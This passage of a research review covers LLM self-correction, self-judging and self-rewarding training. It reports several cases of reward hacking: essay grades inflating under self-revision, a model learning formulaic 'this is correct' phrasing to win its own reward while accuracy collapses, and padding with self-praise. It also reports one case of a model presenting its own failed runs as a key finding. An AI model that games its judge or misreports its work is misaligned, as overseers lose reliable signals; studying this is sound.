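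d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million chains from small models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The models changed their approach in about 6% of the chains, and these chains were usually less accurate than the rest. However, telling a model to reconsider did help when its token probabilities were spread over many options, a sign of uncertainty. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 8.4 points. A model's uncertainty can thus show when another attempt is worthwhile, although it doesn't show what went wrong.

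Larger recent models often improve their answers when asked in a separate prompt to revise them. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this without outside feedback on models including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The largest gains came on logic puzzles that require finding values that satisfy a list of conditions, which is hard, though checking the values only takes substituting them into each condition. Haiku's score rose from 76% to 94% and Mistral Large's from 35% to 65%, and revision changed at most 2% of any model's answers from right to wrong.

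On a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the gains were smaller, and revision made up to 13% of a model's answers worse. Revision tended to help more on tasks that two other models rated as easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, is the closest of these tasks to open-ended work because many clues could be good. Haiku replaced its first clue on 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. The other four models improved, but the gain was statistically significant for only two.

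These results refute the blanket claim that models can't correct their own reasoning. They don't show whether revision is the best use of the extra calls, because the researchers didn't compare it with a majority vote. The researchers also didn't test long-form writing.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including humanities essay questions from South Korean universities and law questions from the California bar exam. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten things a good answer should contain, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met each item. The models could revise up to four times. Revising on its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points to reach 31.3 out of 100, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Scores rose steeply when the researchers told the models which items they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 80 points and reached 98.

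The models evidently had the knowledge and skill to write the missing parts, but they didn't identify what was missing when asked only to improve their answers. A model's doing well after seeing the part of the marking scheme it failed is to be expected, and some of the items may reflect an examiner's choices that no writer could guess. The models did a little better in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made noticeable gains on their own.

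A model may also fail to correct an answer it knows is wrong. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychological test. A valid question needed one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and it could not copy a published question. Three of the eight models also marked all the questions, including their own. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain why, write advice for itself and try again.

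The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. This overstates the improvement, because the models retried only the failed questions, so the score could not fall. Oracle labels gave the earlier methods the same advantage. Of 120 first failures that the researchers classified, 97 were followed by the same kind of fault on the next attempt, which suggests that many of the successes were lucky retries. Models that had to invent their questions gained 11 points, less than those that could search for existing riddles. The marking agreed only moderately with that of human markers.

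### Checks that a model makes for itself

*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest recent results for self-correction. The model works on one problem for many rounds. In each round it writes one or more solutions, selects the best so far, and compares the others with it to work out what went wrong. It adds these lessons to a short list of things to avoid, then plans new strategies for the next round. In the researchers' tests, recording what to avoid worked better than recording what had succeeded.

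Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, reached 100% on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 63.5% to 73.9% and o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. The program had no access to the correct answers, and the researchers describe these results as improvement without external feedback.

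The mathematics gain is small in absolute terms. Each AIME set has 30 problems, and a majority vote over 64 independent attempts already solved 29 problems in the 2025 set with one model and 28 with the other. The new method also ended with a vote, over its 64 rounds, and it missed one problem in two of six runs.

The vote works as a check because each problem has exactly one right answer, a whole number from 0 to 999. Wrong attempts tend to give different numbers, while correct ones agree. The program also keeps a list of answers the model has already rejected.

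For programming, the model writes its own tests, and a computer runs each candidate program against them. With o4-mini, planning different strategies added 3.0 points and running the tests added 7.4. The test results are an external signal, even though nobody supplied the right answer, because the model did not know them before the programs ran.

Such tests still depend on the model's understanding of the problem. In one case, o4-mini had to turn one string of zeros and ones into another at the lowest cost. For four rounds, its programs passed most of its own tests but failed the official ones, because it had overlooked that flipping an already correct digit could save money. It solved the problem in the fifth round, after adding this point to its list. Overall, 28% of all the problems went from failed to solved with this method, and another 15% went from solved to failed.

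Neither check transfers well to an open-ended task. Two good essays on the same question may not agree on anything, so there may be no matching answers to count. A program could group similar ideas and keep the largest group, but this would select the most typical idea, such as a river as a metaphor for time.

A computer can still check parts of an essay or a research proposal by recalculating a figure, looking up a quotation or simulating a proposed mechanism. These checks can catch an idea that rests on a mistake, but a dull idea can pass them all. A model could also write a checklist and mark its essay against it, but it would write and apply the checklist with the same judgment it used to write the essay. The list of things to avoid is easier to transfer, since it could steer new drafts away from ideas the model has already tried. That would add variety, but it wouldn't help the program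 choose which draft to keep.

### Merging drafts instead of judging them

In Generative Self-Aggregation, a method from Li and colleagues, the model writes three drafts and then receives all three in a prompt that asks for a new answer. It does not have to choose among the drafts, score them or point out their errors. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives models much more practice in continuing a text than in judging one, so a method should rely on the skill that models have practiced more.

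The table compares the methods on two sets of open-ended requests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Every method except the single answer used four calls. GPT-4 scored the MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, adjusted for length.

| Method | MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini |
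|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 7.43 | 8.95 | 27.6 | 48.0 |
| Revising (Self-Refine) | 7.30 | 9.02 | 24.4 | 51.6 |
| Choosing one of several drafts | 7.45 | 8.84 | 29.1 | 50.2 |
| Merging three drafts | 7.53 | 9.13 | 29.3 | 55.9 |

Merging scored highest in every column, though it barely beat choosing for Llama 3. On mathematics it did about as well as a majority vote. It beat choosing by the most when only one of the three drafts was right, and it sometimes produced a correct answer from three wrong drafts, which no selection method can do.

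A model that merges drafts still has to judge what to keep from each one, though this judgment is harder to see. Merging also depends on the drafts being different, and more drafts did not always help. On harder mathematics problems, Llama 3 did best with five drafts and slightly worse with more. GPT-4 gave all the scores on open-ended requests and may favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-4o mini, and nobody measured originality. A merged answer can combine the good points of several drafts, but if two drafts are conventional and the third has an unusual idea, the model may well lose that idea in merging them.

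## Essays revised against the model's own score

When a model revises its own draft and scores the new version, only an outside grader can tell whether a higher score means a better draft. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise and grade college application essays, and hired people to grade the same essays. When GPT-3.5 did both the revising and the grading, its grades rose well above the human graders' grades.

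### Five rounds of editing

The researchers started with 23 personal essays by applicants, from a collection made in 2019. One copy of the model, the judge, graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall grade and suggested improvements. A second copy rewrote the essay to follow the suggestions, and the judge graded the result. This went on for five rounds, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles.

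The human graders were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. They used the same rubric as the model. Three people graded each version. No grader saw two versions of the same essay, so graders couldn't reward an essay just for having changed.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar grades. After the rewrites, GPT-3.5's grades were much higher than the human ones, and in the last round the human grades fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both sets of grades kept rising. On the others, the human grades stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in later rounds.

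One applicant wrote about organizing a choral speaking practice that almost nobody attended. GPT-3.5 graded the successive versions of the essay as follows, with a separate grade for originality.

| Criterion | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Detail | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
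| Grammar and punctuation | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first rewrite mostly replaced words with similar ones, and it dropped the applicant's blunt admission of failing as a leader. The story was the same, but the grade for originality went up. The second rewrite made the wind howl "relentlessly" and added two sentences about trust and collaboration. In the third round, the model returned the essay unchanged, yet its grade for detail fell from 9 to 7, so some of the change in these grades is noise.

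Pan and colleagues call the divergence between the two sets of grades reward hacking, although the process involves no training. The writer raises its grade by following the judge's comments.

### What the judge remembers

GPT-3.5 also graded the essays in a fresh prompt, without the earlier drafts and comments, and those grades stayed close to the human ones. A general bias toward its own style can't explain the inflated grades, because it would have inflated the grades in the fresh prompt too. Something about the continuing conversation led the model to give higher grades.

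The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the writer and judge could each see. The model's grades rose above the human grades when both roles saw one round, and rose further when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the model's grades and the human grades was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that seeing the same history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

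A simpler explanation would be that a judge shown its earlier advice gives credit for following it. If so, a judge shown three rounds should have inflated its grades even when the writer was shown only one, and the experiment did not detect this. But with 23 essays in each setting, it could have missed a smaller gap, so neither explanation is secure. Grading every draft in a fresh prompt is an easy precaution whichever is right.

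GPT-4 also graded its rewrites too generously, but by a smaller margin, and the human grades rose in the later rounds. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Measuring the growth of bias

People can reasonably disagree about an essay, but a translation can be plainly wrong. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, used translation, along with mathematics and a writing task with required concepts, to measure how far models overrate their own work. Their main measure is

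bias = average of (model's score − true score).

A positive value means that the model overrates its outputs on average. Because large errors in one direction can cancel many small ones in the other, the researchers also measured how lopsided the errors were. If x and y stand for any two of the model's scoring errors, then

skewness = 1 − (sum of |x − y| over all pairs) ÷ (sum of |x + y| over all pairs).

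This is 0 when the errors are symmetrical around zero, and 1 when the model overrates every output by the same amount.

Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba and three other languages, then revised their translations for up to ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. Most of the true scores came from an automatic comparison with a reference translation. For a sample of Yoruba translations by three of the models, a graduate student marked the errors instead.

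Based on the student's marks, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points over ten rounds, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. GPT-4's skewness rose from 0.45 to 0.69. The translations did not measurably improve. These figures depend on one person's marking, but the automatic comparison also showed bias growing in all four languages.

One sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4's first translation described "rats without diabetes" that had developed diabetes, and both the student and GPT-4 scored it −11. After two revisions, "At this point" had become "Presently" and "rats without diabetes" had become "non-diabetic rats". The student still scored it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0. Revision made the models' translations more fluent by an automatic measure, which may be why the models gave them higher scores.

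The procedure probably caused some of this growth. The program accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which tends to keep versions that the model has overrated. Best-of-n has the same effect. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.8 when it scored one translation per sentence, but 20.9 for the translations it scored highest out of 32.

The models could correct their errors when given external feedback. Xu and colleagues supplied it from a separate program that had access to the reference translation. The program reported each error's location, type and severity, but not the correction. With this feedback, the translations improved from round to round, and GPT-4's sentence about the mice reached a score of −1. Larger model size also helped, as the bias of the largest Llama 2 model leveled off after the fifth round while that of the two smaller ones kept growing.

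### Favoring one's own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Xu and colleagues' formula alone can't identify it, because a judge that overrated everyone's work would also have a positive bias. So they took 100 translations by another system and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. Paraphrasing mostly made the translations worse by the automatic measure, but the models scored the paraphrases higher than the originals. They seem to give higher scores to their own wording, even when another system supplied the content.

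*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models favor their own writing because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized news articles. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person and picked the better one. In a separate test, it had to pick the one it had written. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because, when the order changed, Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time and GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

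All three models favored their own summaries. Differences in quality can't fully explain this, because the models can't all have been applying the same standard. If GPT-4 and Llama 2 judged quality in the same way, and GPT-4 preferred its own summary in 70% of pairs, Llama 2 should prefer its own in the other 30%. In the experiment, the two shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models. The models might simply have preferred different styles, with each writing in the style it preferred.

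The link between models recognizing their own summaries and preferring them is stronger evidence of favoritism. Without extra training, GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles and their summaries, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Their preference for their own summaries grew roughly in proportion to their ability to recognize them. Better writing doesn't explain the growing preference, because judges on average slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

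In another test, the researchers labeled each summary with its writer's name, sometimes swapping the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name. The text had not changed, so quality can't explain the switch. The effect was unclear on the other collection and for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues don't consider their results proof that recognition causes the preference.

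A model's ability to recognize its own writing may matter less in a self-judging loop, where the judge often gets one unlabeled draft at a time. When the models were given single summaries, only GPT-4 could distinguish its own from others' with any accuracy, and even GPT-4 strongly tended to answer that it had not written them.

### Familiar text and better text

A judge could also favor its own writing without recognizing it, by favoring any text it can easily predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each next token. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, which produced it by drawing likely tokens. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), Wataoka and colleagues showed in 2024 that judges score low-perplexity text higher than people do, whoever wrote it.

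In a loop that produces ideas, a preference for familiar text would be worse than self-preference because it favors the most ordinary draft. Self-preference adds the same bonus to every draft, since they all come from the same model, and so leaves their ranking unchanged. It matters more when the loop starts from a person's work, as Pan and colleagues' did, because it could favor any rewrite over the original.

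Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, gives judges this preference. They followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training and had each version write very short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. Post-training made the stories more predictable. When measured with a raw model from the other family, they were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr.

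Training hardly changed how the judges chose the better of two stories. By the best estimate, no judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as 1 percentage point. The researchers put the upper limit at about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

This is evidence that post-training didn't create a strong preference for familiar writing in these models, but it doesn't rule out an earlier preference. Before post-training, OLMo-2 already favored the more predictable story by about 2.5 points in a typical pair. The experiment also doesn't test self-preference, since no model judged stories from its own family.

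The researchers then tried to find out whether judges prefer the more predictable of two equally good stories, but they couldn't produce enough such pairs. Asking a Zephyr model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature did, but some of the stories stopped making sense. In one, a river was missing from a map that had shown it a sentence earlier. The researchers also read eight pairs without knowing how each story was produced, and they preferred the more predictable story in six.

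So a judge that had preferred the predictable stories in those pairs would often have been right. To show that a judge is biased toward familiar text, researchers need unusual texts, perhaps from better human or AI writers, that independent readers consider just as good as the familiar ones.

### Asking for the more creative story

Before measuring the judges' preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table gives the percentage of 60 pairs in which each judge preferred the intact story. The first stage of post-training teaches a model to imitate example answers, and the second trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. OLMo-2 has a third stage, which rewards it on tasks with checkable answers.

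| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before post-training | 95 | 100 |
| OLMo-2, after the first stage | 47 | 97 |
| OLMo-2, after the second stage | 47 | 98 |
| OLMo-2, after the third stage | 48 | 98 |
| Zephyr, before post-training | 88 | 97 |
| Zephyr, after the first stage | 13 | 88 |
| Zephyr, after the second stage | 40 | 98 |

When asked which story was more creative, the trained OLMo-2 judges mostly chose whichever came first. After its first training stage, Zephyr chose the text with shuffled words 87% of the time, and did so confidently. The researchers think it rated unusual text as creative, whether or not the text made sense.

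The same request had led the students in Rietzschel's experiment to choose more original ideas, but these small models judged worse when the instruction said "more creative" instead of "better". Larger models may well understand the word, but a developer who wants a judge to reward novelty, as Gwern's critic does, should first test that judge on nonsense. Even with "better", the judges preferred a story that answered the prompt to one written for a different prompt in only 50% to 70% of pairs.

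### Current models at real work

All these judges are small or old models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

An earlier round of the test shows how a recent model can misjudge its own results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, and that the models generally did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones such as coding. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and would probably have counted the mistake as a strength if it had graded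 its own report.

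## Training a model on its own verdicts

Best-of-n and revision leave the model unchanged. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) retrained a model using the scores it gave its own answers. They hoped that a better model would also judge better, and could then train a still better one.

### The self-rewarding loop

The researchers, from Meta and New York University, started with Llama 2 70B before it had learned to follow instructions. They first trained it on 3,200 requests with highly ranked human answers and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the scores that agreed with the ranking. So human data shaped both the model's writing and its judging before it began training on its own verdicts.

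Each round then has four steps:

1. A model writes new requests after seeing a few examples. In the main experiments, a separate model, Llama 2-Chat, did this.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model marks each answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the program averages the marks.
4. The program pairs the answer that has the highest mark with the one that has the lowest, discards pairs with equal marks, and trains the model to prefer the first answer.

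The judging prompt gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. To earn the fourth point, an answer must be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the score depends on style as well as content. Before the model was trained on judging examples, it ordered 65% of pairs as people had with this prompt, but only 27% with another that asked it to choose between five levels of quality.

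### Direct preference optimization

The training method in the fourth step is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It needs only pairs of answers with one labeled as better. During training, it compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of the round. For each answer, let

shift = log(probability under the model ÷ probability under the frozen copy).

The shift is positive if the model has become more likely to write that answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

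loss = −log σ(β × (shift of preferred answer − shift of rejected answer)),

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how soon the loss levels off, and so how far the model moves from the copy. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.1.

At the start, both shifts are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the difference between the shifts is 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49.

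The formula doesn't account for how much better the preferred answer is. A pair with scores of 4.3 and 4 counts as much as a pair with scores of 5 and 1, and a pair ranked in the wrong order trains the model just as strongly toward the worse answer. The rejected answers still matter, because the model didn't improve when Yuan and colleagues trained it only to imitate its top-scoring answers.

### The gains and who measured them

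GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 805 requests against GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 9.9% of the comparisons after training on the human data, 15.4% after one round of training on its own verdicts, and 20.4% after two. Claude 2 won 17.2%.

Its answers also became more than twice as long on average. Model judges tend to give longer answers higher marks, and the researchers acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. For 50 requests, three of the researchers compared each pair of answers without knowing which version had written them, and found that the versions improved in the same order. This is the only human evidence. The researchers also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare versions during training and help decide when to stop each round.

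The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose slightly, from 78.7% of pairs before the two rounds to 81.7% after them, although neither round included new examples of judging. The researchers suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the judging prompt.

Reasoning improved less, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. The researchers conclude that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They tried no further rounds and expected the gains to level off eventually. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

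### Training the judge as well

If a model gets better at writing answers but not at judging them, it may soon be unable to tell good answers from better ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the model a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares its own judgments.

The model writes seven answers to each request and marks each one up to 11 times. The program finds the answer whose marks vary most, and the meta-judge compares the written judgments of that answer two at a time to decide which applies the criteria more accurately. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best judgment to the worst, alongside the usual training on answers. To stop answers from getting longer, the program uses the shortest answer with nearly the highest mark as the preferred example and the longest with nearly the lowest mark as the rejected one.

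The researchers started with Llama 3 8B and compared the method with ordinary self-rewarding, using the same length control for both. The table shows each version's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start, after human examples of judging | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
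| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Most of the final advantage appeared in the fourth round, although the researchers trained the judge only in the first two. On a second, harder set of requests, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The evidence that training the judge helps is therefore weaker than the evidence that the loop as a whole helps.

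The meta-judge also became increasingly biased toward higher marks. It chose the judgment with the higher mark 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The judge learned to give higher marks, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones.

These judges were weak when measured against GPT-4. When GPT-4 clearly preferred one of two answers, the original Llama 3 model agreed with it 56% of the time, and the model after four rounds of meta-rewarding agreed 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The fourth-round judge did better on the kind of pairs used in training, which consist of the answers it rated best and worst out of seven. GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of those choices, and with 64.4% of the choices made by the judge from ordinary self-rewarding. Evidently, a weak judge can supply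 useful training pairs if the program uses only the answers with the highest and lowest average scores.

### How much a round can add

The generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues measured also applies to loops that retrain the model. Let f be the generator and g the judge. The judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x determines a weight w, and the selection changes the probability of each answer to

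f\*(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(g's score for y).

The gap is the average quality of answers from f\* minus that of answers from f. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers the judge accepts and 0 for the rest. Suppose three of five answers to an arithmetic problem are right, and the judge accepts two of the right answers and one wrong one. Accuracy rises from 60% across all five answers to 66.7% among the accepted ones, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Selection can only change the probability of answers the model could already produce, so it can't add an idea that had no chance of appearing.

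A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. To compare models of different strength, Song and colleagues divide the gap on each prompt by how far the generator's average quality falls short of the best possible quality, then average the results. When the judges reasoned before giving a mark, this relative gap, unlike the absolute gap, grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation.

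On some tasks the gap vanished. Models in the Qwen-2 family answered between 7% and 41% of trivia questions correctly, but selecting among their own answers never added as much as one point, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. Most of the models also gained nothing from judging their own sudoku grids, which is more surprising because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. The largest Qwen-2 model, however, solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles and gained 17 points. The researchers suspect that the smaller models had seen many checked sums in pretraining but few checked sudokus.

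Repeated rounds brought diminishing returns. When the researchers retrained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had selected themselves, the gap on school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. The models also lost diversity. After each round, a 7B model was more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. It lost some rare correct answers, possibly because the judge failed to recognize them.

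This loss matters more for generating research ideas than for solving mathematics problems. A mathematics problem needs only one right answer, and a common one is enough. Good new research ideas are rare, and training a model on its own verdicts tends to remove them.

### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds can succeed where a single round fails. Their mathematical model of the loop has no judging prompt. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, which makes it a reward for confidence. They describe the starting model by

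κ = average over prompts of 1 ÷ (probability of the model's most likely answer).

If the model gives its favorite answer a probability of 50% on every prompt, κ is 2, and if it gives it 1%, κ is 100. Fu and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases, a single round with n training pairs must leave the model unsure of its own favorite answer on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ ÷ n). After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the favorite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

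(1 ÷ (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The second term in the brackets shrinks with every round, which the researchers interpret as the loop overcoming a poor start.

The proof assumes that training can reach the ideal model for its objective, and that c and γ stay above zero throughout. Because c also covers the starting model, κ can't exceed 1/c, and the second term can't exceed the first. For given values of c, γ and n, more rounds can therefore at most halve the bound.

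The theorem also doesn't guarantee good answers, since a model that becomes certain of a bad answer still satisfies it. In this setting, the loop performs sharpening, which moves probability onto answers the model already favored without adding new information. Sharpening is consistent with the loss of diversity in Song and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 preferred the answers of Yuan and colleagues' later models.

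### A small judge with a checklist

A small model can usefully judge its own open-ended answers if it is given criteria to judge them by. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A frozen copy of the original model decided whether each answer met each criterion. The program then estimated how much each token had contributed to the verdict and gave the tokens that contributed more a larger share of the reward.

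The researchers repeated the training of one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with larger models as judges. The table gives its scores on four sets of test questions before training and after training with each judge.

| Test | Before training | Judge: copy of itself, 1.5B | Judge: Qwen2.5 7B | Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | Judge: Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
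| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

No larger judge beat the copy by 2 points or more on any test. But in Song and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a 7B model's answers improved by 2.0 points when the model chose among them itself and by 5.3 points when a 72B model chose.

The rubrics probably account for much of the difference. Deciding whether an answer mentions a particular symptom takes less skill than deciding whether the answer is good. The rubrics also gave the judge information that the generator lacked, as the lists of missing items did in *RefineBench*. Another model did the final grading using the same kind of rubric, so the scores show that the trained model met more of the criteria, but not that doctors or scientists would prefer its answers.

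### Accuracy collapses while the reward rises

Without a checklist, a model can learn a great deal from its own verdicts and then lose what it learned. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on school mathematics without showing it the answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward.

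At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. Some of the rise may reflect formatting, because the program counted only answers the model placed in a box. Song and colleagues also saw accuracy rise because training taught their models the required format.

Rentschler and Roberts then let the training run much longer. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned to write text that made a "Yes" more likely, whether or not the answer was right.

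Accuracy collapsed again even when the researchers averaged the model's own verdicts with those of three models from different developers. The generator found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

When the judge saw the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. So correct answers for a small share of problems can keep a judge useful across a much larger set, at least when all the problems are alike. The researchers could also have stopped training when accuracy peaked, but finding the peak requires some correct answers too. Essays have no correct answers to show the judge, and nobody has tested whether human ratings of 1% of essays would keep it useful.

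Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2, a leading 2025 model with a trillion weights, on both open-ended tasks and tasks with checkable answers. According to the company's technical report, the model compares pairs of its own answers to open-ended requests against several rubrics, and its preferences become the reward. Some of the rubrics penalize opening compliments and sentences that explain why the answer is good. The company keeps updating the judge with results from the checkable tasks. Both the rubrics and the checkable tasks provide signals from outside the model. The method depends on better judgment of checkable tasks carrying over to essays and conversation.

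### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that when a developer tests several judges on stories that people have already compared, the most accurate judge can be the wrong one to train with.

Researchers trained a 32B reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges, from 0.6B to 14B, to reproduce its verdicts. Some of these judges reasoned before answering, and others answered immediately. Each smaller judge chose between new pairs of stories written by a model, and the researchers used those choices to train that model with DPO. The reference judge then rated the results.

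The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on human stories at every model size, but the judges that answered immediately trained the better writer in seven of eight comparisons. One 4B judge that reasoned trained a better writer when its accuracy was 79% than after further training raised it to 82%.

A possible reason is that the accuracy test uses human stories, while the writer's stories change throughout training and may come to differ greatly from them. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, because the two kinds of judge also had different training. The reference judge answers at once and may favor the same kinds of stories as other judges that do. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the best stories, it chose the story from the answer-at-once group 42 times, close to an even split.

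Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. This differs from the result in *Grad2Reward*, perhaps because these judges compared stories without a checklist. Highly rated stories could still be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated stage of training began with the same line.

### What hacked writing looks like

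Two other projects describe in more detail how writing gets worse when a model trains too long on a judge's score. Both used separately trained judges, so the faults don't come from a model favoring its own work.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of judge to train Qwen3 32B to write in Chinese. One gave each text a single score. The other compared each text with a randomly chosen answer from the same model, writing a critique of both before scoring them.

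The model trained on single scores began to produce gibberish, yet its average of 8.87 out of 10 on the public benchmark WritingBench was the highest of any model in the comparison. On the company's own test, where the scores agreed closely with human judgments, it got 2.83, compared with 3.84 for the model trained on comparisons. As in the Reddit experiments, training with the more accurate judge led to worse writing. The single-score judge picked the text people preferred in 65% of pairs of creative texts, compared with 58% for the comparing judge.

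The single-score model also padded its responses with passages explaining how well the text met the request. These passages averaged 22% of the length of its responses, compared with 4% for the other model. In a separate test, which started from a model that had already learned to write from examples, people did prefer the results of training on comparisons. They favored the trained version 47 times and the original 13 times, with 106 ties.

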